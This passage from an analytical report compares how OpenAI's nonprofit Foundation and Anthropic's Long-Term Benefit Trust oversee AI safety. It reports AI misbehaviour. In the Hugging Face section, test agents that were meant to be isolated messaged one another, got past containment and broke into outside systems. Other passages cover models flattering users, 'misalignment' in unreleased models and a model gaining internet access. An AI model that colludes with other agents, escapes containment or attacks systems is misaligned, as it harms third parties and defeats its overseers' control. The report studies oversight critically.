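The rule's reach also depends on what counts as a safety matter, and OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". A check for suicidal messages would surely qualify. It is less clear whether the rule would have covered the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users. OpenAI's staff treated that update as a question of the model's tone until after the launch. On young users, the agreement requires only that OpenAI "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", and it sets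 no standard for how effective those measures must be.

Fortune also reported that OpenAI had removed the last reference to safety from the mission statement on its tax forms. OpenAI said it had rephrased the mission and still planned to pursue it mainly by trying to build safe AGI. The change probably has little legal effect, since the agreements refer to the mission in the nonprofit's founding certificate, and launching something dangerous wouldn't benefit humanity under either wording.

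### The committee that can halt releases

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviews how the company develops and releases models. It can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the company's own risk rules would allow it.

OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, two weeks after it launched GPT-4o. The first four members included Altman (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to supervise his own decisions until he left the committee that September. Its chair is now Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies AI safety, according to OpenAI. The agreements bar the chair from the company's board but let him attend its meetings and see the information its directors get.

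Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman* is the best available evidence that the committee uses its powers. Elon Musk brought the case over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said the committee had delayed other releases by asking for more data, and he recalled no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony in a progress report and calls it encouraging.

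Delays like these rarely become public, so sworn testimony about them is valuable. But outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, why, or whether either delay came after the 2025 agreements. A formal delay could mean holding back a dangerous model for two months or waiting two days for a missing test result. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything that would cost OpenAI much money.

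The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. A committee without its own staff has to rely on the people it supervises to tell it about problems. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about staff for safety research, so he may not have meant that the Foundation leaves oversight to the company.

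The Foundation could get the committee more help if it needs it. The company must give the Foundation the staff and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks help, the Foundation's directors are as responsible as the company's managers.

### Nine people on two boards

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by campaigners who want stricter supervision of OpenAI. If the Foundation considered removing the company's board for neglecting safety, those nine would be voting on their own removal.

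Some overlap is useful, because directors who attend the company's meetings know more about it than outsiders would. Directors on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. But the agreements don't require the Foundation's board to have an independent majority. They required two directors to serve only on that board, Kolter and, within a year, one other.

That other director is Paul Christiano, whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced on September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. He also joined the SSC and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. From 2017 to 2021, he led research at OpenAI on making AI systems act as people intend, and he later founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He advises the US government on AI safety, and in that job he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

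The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that Paul Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board was a public relations move. The timing is consistent with that, since OpenAI was facing heavy criticism over a security incident. But a company that wanted only good publicity could have chosen someone less critical. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, Christiano has warned that people could irreversibly lose control of AI in the near future, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

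Other directors have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. Taylor is chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI partner. The *OpenAI Report Card* also lists OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the restructuring agreements. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own stock in Cerebras. Altman also owns a roughly $1.7 billion stake in Helion, an energy company that has been discussing power sales with OpenAI.

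None of this proves that a director has traded safety for money. A director who owns stock in a supplier might want OpenAI to keep growing and buying, and so have a reason to dislike long delays. The agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent, but they let the board decide who counts as independent. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the standard it uses.

### A rich guardian

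The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on its tax filing, which values its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The holdings are $140.2 billion of company stock and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. A year earlier, the nonprofit had about $14 million on hand.

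The OpenAI Foundation has spent very little of its wealth so far. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 of its year-end assets. Grants have since sped up. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese article on the same filing, reports that the Foundation has approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions. US law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year. For the Foundation's $167 billion, that would be $8.35 billion, and it would have to sell stock to spend that much. The rule doesn't apply, because the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation.

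The OpenAI Foundation lists three initial programs: life sciences, support for civil society, and "AI resilience", which funds technical ways to reduce AI's risks. The resilience program could pay for safeguards that any chatbot maker could use. None of the three is meant to oversee OpenAI.

The Foundation's wealth also gives it a stake in the company's growth. If a safety decision lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation's stock would lose about $1.4 billion, more than all the grants it approved in those eight months. The SSC's members must ignore that loss when they decide on a release, because the Foundation is a stockholder too. They may find that difficult if they believe the money would cure diseases.

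### Gaps in the safety framework

The SSC oversees OpenAI, which has its own written safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework. They describe how the company tests its models for severe dangers and which safeguards each level of danger requires. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It doesn't cover a chatbot that flatters its users or answers a suicidal teenager badly, so the committee has no comparable thresholds to apply to most consumer harms.

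OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year but last updated it in April 2025, according to Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report. The framework therefore didn't mention the company's new structure or the SSC's power to halt releases. It also left out safeguards for models at the highest danger level, "Critical", because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level.

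The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

A reasonable argument for the competitor clause is that OpenAI prevents much less harm by holding back a model if people can already get an equally dangerous one from a rival. But if every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, commits it to stop competing with a careful, like-minded project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The agreements require the company to publish the charter, but the commitment isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, so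 it probably isn't legally binding. The SSC could refuse to let OpenAI relax its safeguards under the clause, since the committee's authority doesn't depend on the framework's thresholds.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. It covers released models, but it covers models in internal use only "in some cases". It also omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version and doubts that OpenAI will honor the promises it left out. OpenAI (2026) replies that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Both descriptions can be accurate, because OpenAI may intend to keep its stricter promises even though California can penalize it only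 for breaking the weaker document.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The models were working as agents, which carry out tasks on their own. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and around 700 took part in the attack. They copied some of Hugging Face's private code and got into OpenAI's research systems.

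The weeks before the attack matter more as a test of oversight than the attack itself. Not For Private Gain reconstructed those weeks from press coverage and OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | A team noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages | Did not understand the significance |
| June 27 | Staff traced suspicious activity to a test | Advised that stopping it "was not required" |
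| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server | Repaired it and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reported an attack | Announced on July 21 that OpenAI's models were responsible |

On at least three occasions before the attack, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests or asked the SSC whether to continue. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing the investigation into the attack.

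The committee's best-known power did not help here, because OpenAI hadn't released the models. Its authority also covers model development, so it could probably have demanded safer tests. But it needed to know about the warning signs first, and a few part-time directors were unlikely to discover them without their own staff. The committee also may not have known that one of OpenAI's monitoring systems, which checks a model's written reasoning, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", as OpenAI acknowledged.

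The incident shows that the Foundation's powers failed to prevent an event of the kind they cover. It doesn't show that nonprofit control works worse than other structures, because models from Anthropic and Meta, which have quite different structures, also got into outside organizations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious of them.

### Two pauses

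On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had made its new safeguards more urgent, but denied that they were a direct reaction to it. The company had determined that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a Critical cybersecurity risk, the level at which its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing.

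The framework had some effect, then, but it lacked safeguards for Critical models, so OpenAI had to devise them when the model already existed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework, and that Altman had acknowledged "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models, meaning they sometimes acted against their developers' intentions. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating.

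Along with the pause, OpenAI promised more monitoring and better security in *Pacing our model development*, and said it would apply them earlier in training, not only before a public release. That would address one of the main failures in the Hugging Face incident. The new monitoring also costs money because it adds 20% to the computing needed during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

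After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes that followed, including a ban on live internet access during frontier training and a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds.

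These pauses are evidence that OpenAI will give up time for safety, which a company that cared only about beating its rivals would be reluctant to do. They cost less than delaying a launch, though, because ChatGPT stayed on sale and kept earning money while researchers waited. It is also unclear whether the SSC ordered either pause. If managers made the decision themselves, the pauses are better evidence of their judgment, or of the effect of public criticism that summer, than of nonprofit control.

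OpenAI doubts that it can keep doing this alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a post in which the company said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued for rules that would bind every leading laboratory. This reasoning matches the launch table above, where a company gains from waiting only if its rival waits too.

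### Letting outsiders in

OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organizations examine its safety work from the inside. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which all study the behavior or inner workings of AI models. The organizations publish their own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

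The pilot's terms are limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with access only to what the agreed scope covers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but he considers the four organizations good choices and welcomes the project.

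Apollo also negotiated the right to explain publicly what it could and couldn't examine, which keeps readers from mistaking a narrow inspection for a full one. Any auditor of a consumer safeguard would need the same right. But the assessors are mainly looking at whether models deceive people or undermine human control. Of the announced projects, Transluce's planned review of OpenAI's tests for manipulation comes closest to the harms in the ChatGPT cases. Nobody has announced an inspection of how well ChatGPT responds to a distressed teenager after an hour of conversation.

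### California goes to court

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI Group and the Foundation over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper supervision. It blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

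OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* puts more weight on what the company was trying to learn. It explains that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to fully test their cyber abilities. Nobody had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they got past controls that should have contained them. OpenAI concludes that the whole industry needs stronger standards. Testing a model without its usual safeguards is a sensible way to find out how dangerous it is, but it makes containment and monitoring more important, and the state says both were inadequate.

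According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the cases were. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. The restructuring agreements require senior managers to be available to meet the office every quarter and to keep it informed about the company's operations. If the accusation is true, those meetings didn't give the state what it needed to supervise OpenAI.

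California based the case on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which it could use against a company with any structure, so it didn't need the Foundation's special duties to sue. Naming the Foundation as a defendant puts pressure on the nonprofit's directors, who might otherwise leave the company to answer for the attack. But any penalty the Foundation paid would come from money meant for the public.

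### The missing report

The agreements also require the company to publish a report at least once a year showing progress toward its mission. This is stricter than Delaware's PBC law, which would have let OpenAI report every two years and only to its stockholders. A year had passed by the end of October 2026, but there was no sign of a first report by early December. The agreements don't set a date, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the year.

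Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the report to explain which decisions count as safety matters, when and why the SSC has delayed models, and what staff told the committee before the Hugging Face attack. It also wants confirmation that the Foundation will keep its power over the board and the SSC will keep its contractual rights after OpenAI lists its shares.

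## How is Anthropic's trust built, and has it restrained the company?

Anthropic also lets a body with a public purpose, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), choose most of its directors. The trust has no financial stake in the company, so unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it would lose no money if a safety decision lowered the company's value.

### The trustees

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it justified the structure by pointing to externalities. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over harms to them, but the general public can't, and only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic expected AI to cause unusually large harms and benefits for outsiders, so it created "a different kind of stockholder" to represent them.

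The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and trustees have elected their successors since then. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Before appointing anyone, they must notify a committee of Anthropic's board (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*) and consult the directors and the chief executive (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Morley, Berger and Simmerman were Anthropic's outside lawyers and helped design the trust.

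The only original trustee still serving is the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October 2026. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who is known mainly for that work, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) says the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Trustees without expertise in AI safety may find it harder to know which questions to ask about a new model.

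The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that he was lenient towards Anthropic as a trustee, but trustees who might want a job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if they own none of its stock.

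### What the trust controls

The trust's power comes from a single share of Class T stock, which carries no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Zinner notes that one of the four seats requires additional approval, so the trustees may not be able to fill a majority of the board on their own.

The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous reading of the company's charter (loops, 2026), these include handing over a sufficiently capable model or transferring a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to object through their directors but doesn't let them veto the action.

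Trustees can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. OpenAI's agreements give its Foundation a stronger claim to resources, because the Foundation's board decides what counts as reasonable.

Anthropic's stock market filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In 2023, Anthropic expected the trust to focus on extreme events, for example by making sure that leaders test models for catastrophic risks instead of making it their top priority to launch first.

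If Anthropic made the homework chatbot, the trustees couldn't order the company to build the crisis check, but they could choose directors who cared about unhappy teenagers, and those directors could instruct the managers to build it. However, the board of a company valued at $1.5 trillion would probably never consider a check that costs $5 million a year, and the trustees would have little reason to ask about it.

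The trust also hasn't always filled the four board seats it controls. The anonymous blog post *the trust* dates the trust's majority to April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joined the board. Another director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. The trustees were responsible for filling his seat, but loops reports that it was still empty in early October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. So the trust's directors held a majority for less than seven weeks that spring and then lost it for months.

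### Who can overrule the trust

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023 and built in these "failsafe" provisions. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained directors. Neither Anthropic nor Morley and colleagues gave the percentages at the time.

That omission worried outside critics. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that stockholders might be able to overrule the trustees. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that under an earlier charter the trust would be well protected against charter amendments once it elected three of the five directors Anthropic then had. It might still be exposed to changes in the separate trust agreement, which was secret. loops found no way for stockholders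 to override the trust in the September 2026 charter, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement.

Anthropic published the trust agreement on October 26, 2026, as an exhibit to its stock market filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). For the previous three years, outsiders had been asked to rely on the trust without knowing who could dismiss it.

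Overruling the trust now depends on who agrees as well as on how much stock they own. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Outside investors are much less likely to be able to do so now, because the founders cast 50.1% of the general vote and no supermajority of that vote is possible without them. The same Fortune article covered a paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's.

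Enforcement is also private. Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. By contrast, California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court over its restructuring agreement.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic created the founders' voting power for its November 2026 listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that this power was meant to help protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which proposed the listing, sets out five classes of stock.

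| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote together | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

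In the general vote, stockholders elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose and decide most other questions. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1%. Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock, so they can't keep their say in the company.

The founders' voting power far exceeds their share of ownership. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders holds about 240 million Class A shares. At the offering price of $83 a share, their combined stakes are worth about $139 billion, or roughly 9% of the company. A founder can give away 98% of those shares and keep a say in how the Class F share votes. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still control the general vote.

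### The listing and the pledges

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of stock to the public and another $26 billion privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Including the extra shares its banks had the option to buy, the total was nearly $120 billion. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing stockholders who sold.

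This money reduces the need to please investors in the next funding round, but Anthropic has already promised much of it to suppliers. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. The total over a much longer period is roughly $900 billion, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the computing portion at $895.4 billion. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover the computing commitments, so it has to grow quickly regardless of who elects its board.

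Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They are worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The fund will donate to charities and may directly support people AI has harmed, such as workers who lose their jobs to it. The seven co-founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, about $112 billion in total. Together the fund and the pledges exceed the $167 billion that the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025, though the founders' part is only pledged.

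The gifts could do a lot of good, but they give the public no extra say over safety. The fund is separate from the trust, and its Class N shares have no vote. Rijo also found agreements that permanently give Amodei the votes of two charities that own Anthropic stock, so a donated share can still add to the chief executive's influence. Giving away 80% reduces what each founder personally gains from an early launch, but each keeps about $4 billion in stock, and the amount that reaches charity still rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

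### Who wins a disagreement

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to launch a new model now, and the trustees want six more weeks of testing. The trustees can advise a delay but can't order one. If the board is full and the four directors the trust elects all agree, they can outvote the other three to delay the launch or even replace the chief executive. The founders can't use their 50.1% to remove those four directors, because only the trust can elect or remove them.

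Directors chosen by the trust don't have to follow its wishes, though. They have the same balancing duty as any PBC director, and they may decide that the launch is right. The trustees can respond by replacing them, but may not have time to do so during a six-week dispute.

The founders could respond by asking employees to help them change the trust. The same alliance of founders and employees defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, even though it had no formal power over the board. At Anthropic, on Mowshowitz's reading, such an alliance can lawfully overrule the trustees. Employees might well side with the trustees, since many care about safety. But they also own stock, and their managers would be telling them the delay was unnecessary.

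If outside investors want the launch and both the trustees and the founders oppose it, the investors lose, even if the public's shares vote unanimously for it. Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. In that respect, the structure strongly protects against the market pressure that Lévesque considers decisive.

Investors can still apply pressure through contracts. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, although Anthropic blacked out the targets. If a delay caused Anthropic to miss a target, it could lose money even if no investor had a vote. Zinner finds that suppliers have such rights but cautions that this doesn't show they have used them to influence the company. Google's purchase at the listing turned $10 billion of its promised financing into cash, which reduced the amount still subject to conditions.

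If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and public investors may then decide the matter. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. After that, Class A holders would elect three directors and the trust four. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left.

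Anthropic could give up its PBC status only if the trust's directors and the founders both agreed, because the directors could refuse to propose the change and the founders could vote it down.

### Advice on Mythos

The trust's clearest acts have been board appointments. It appointed Narasimhan and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and loops infers by process of elimination that it also chose Chris Liddell. These appointments show that the trust has used its main power, but not whether its directors have ever voted against management.

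The best evidence that the trustees influenced a launch is their reported advice to limit the release of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, under a program called Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. By delaying a wider release, Anthropic gave up some sales and protected people who weren't its customers.

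The advice was still a weak test of the trust's power. Anthropic's managers had their own reasons to fear a wide release, so the trustees may not have needed to restrain them, and the managers were free to ignore the advice. A recorded case in which the trust's directors stopped a launch that managers wanted would be much stronger evidence.

### The Pentagon dispute and outside evaluators

Anthropic's most expensive public refusal came in February 2026, when the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that current AI isn't reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. The department then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its contract with the department,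 worth up to $200 million, and its business with defense contractors.

A company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the terms. But Amodei announced the refusal, and there is no public sign that the trustees decided it, so it is evidence about the founders' values rather than the trust's influence. The refusal also concerned what a government may do with Claude, which makes it weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a safeguard for ordinary users that delayed a launch.

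Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

This arrangement has broader terms than OpenAI's pilot. METR's staff can compare what Anthropic tells the public with what they see inside, which makes some safeguards easier to verify. But unlike bank examiners, they don't work for a regulator that can punish the company. METR can publish a criticism but can't halt a release, and Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. METR's access also comes from management, although the trustees could make good use of the findings. The trustees can ask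 for external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

### The end of the unilateral pause

Two days before Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic weakened its best-known promise. In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it had promised to stop developing more dangerous models if its safeguards weren't adequate, whatever its competitors did. According to *the trust*, the version of February 24, 2026 requires the company to stop only if it leads the AI race and the risk of catastrophe is material.

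The first condition removes most of the promise's force. A company in second place would never have to stop, and a company in first place could argue that the race was too close to tell who was leading. The old promise required Anthropic to wait even when it would earn more by launching, as in the launch table above, but the new one does not require it to wait in many of the cases where waiting costs the most.

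*The trust* lists three reasons Anthropic gave. Tests often left it unclear whether a model had reached a dangerous level, which weakened the public case for the rules. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the strictest safeguards needed coordination across the whole industry, which one company couldn't provide.

The blog post adds an explanation from Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic. He wrote that the strict commitment had put pressure on teams to play down their models' abilities, because a high rating could force the company to stop. His explanation is plausible, but in giving it he also admits that a safeguard was failing inside the company, where outsiders couldn't see it.

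Anthropic could have solved that problem without relaxing the rule by letting outside evaluators at METR make the measurement, since they don't lose a bonus when a launch is delayed. Anthropic did bring them in eight months later, but the rule they might have enforced was already gone.

There is no public evidence that the trustees requested or opposed the change. The trust's directors couldn't have blocked it on their own because the fourth hadn't yet joined the board. They have had at least seven months since April to press for a stricter rule, but Anthropic hasn't announced one.

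In June 2026, days after confidentially filing for its listing, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). That is consistent with Amodei's position in January and with the economic models, in which neither company wants to wait alone. But OpenAI, which has no trust like Anthropic's, paused some of its work alone that August and again in September.

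### The race to self-improving AI

The October filing shows most clearly what Anthropic expects to do instead of waiting. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI so that each generation speeds up the next. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators on its own but treats other measures to slow frontier AI development as steps the whole industry must adopt.

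Companies list every danger to their business in a stock market filing because investors can sue over one that they left out, so a warning about rivals isn't in itself a promise to race. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic made itself sound more like a normal company than it is, and understated both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. Even so, Anthropic's plan is hard to reconcile with a readiness to stop alone, because a company that must automate its research before its rivals do can't give up many months.

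Anthropic's founding argument for competing, as it wrote in 2023, is that good safety research requires frontier models, that those models require commercial success, and that it can start a "race to the top" on safety only if it is a serious competitor. The METR arrangement gives the argument some support, since OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors a month later. But OpenAI had also promised such access in September and was under heavy criticism over the Hugging Face attack. The argument can justify almost any launch, however, and nobody has said in advance what would count against it.

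Critics made this complaint publicly on November 18, two days before the share sale closed. In a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the organizers also cited the February decision on pauses. The signers included computer scientist Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker and physicist Max Tegmark. By November 24 the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures.

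The statement is based on conduct that Anthropic has largely acknowledged, so the dispute is mostly about what that conduct means. The signers range from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. They can agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved but disagree about whether the company should slow down, so the breadth of support is weaker evidence than it seems of what Anthropic should do.

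The criticism also concerns decisions the trust was built to handle. Anthropic said in 2023 that trustees should make sure its leaders don't put being first to market above all other objectives. If the four trustees believe that racing to automate AI research is safer than letting a rival do it first, they have not publicly explained why. They can act through their power to elect four directors if they disagree with the plan.

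## Do companies with a public purpose behave differently from ordinary ones?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each let a body with a public purpose choose most or all of their directors. Google, Meta and xAI have no such body, so their records give a rough idea of how AI companies behave without one.

### Grades for five companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 from company documents, test results, press reports and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0. The table also gives scores from a year earlier, taken from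 the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Structure | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade | Current harms | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Ordinary | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | C | C- |
| Meta | Ordinary | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
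| xAI | Ordinary since May 2024 | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with a public purpose, came first and second. If the order of the five companies were random, that would happen one time in ten. Google DeepMind, the highest-scoring ordinary company, finished only 0.27 points behind OpenAI but 1.36 ahead of xAI, another ordinary company. Google and Meta improved more over the year than Anthropic or OpenAI, though the institute added some indicators in that time.

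Part of the comparison is circular, because one of the four governance indicators is whether a company's legal setup commits it to put safety before profit. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore earn credit for the structures whose effect is in question. But the ranking stays the same when governance is excluded. The average letter grades in the other five domains are 2.46 for Anthropic, 2.12 for OpenAI, 2.00 for Google DeepMind, 1.00 for Meta and 0.54 for xAI.

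More seriously, the institute can't verify what companies tell it. A company that publishes a lot about its safeguards will tend to do well, and Anthropic's best grade, a B+, is for sharing information. The grades for current harms rely heavily on standard tests of the models, which the institute acknowledges miss much real harm, including self-harm and wrongful deaths. A parent can therefore learn very little from Anthropic's B- about whether Claude would notice that a teenager needs help in a long conversation. The experts also had no evidence from after early June, so their grades for OpenAI don't reflect the Hugging Face attack.

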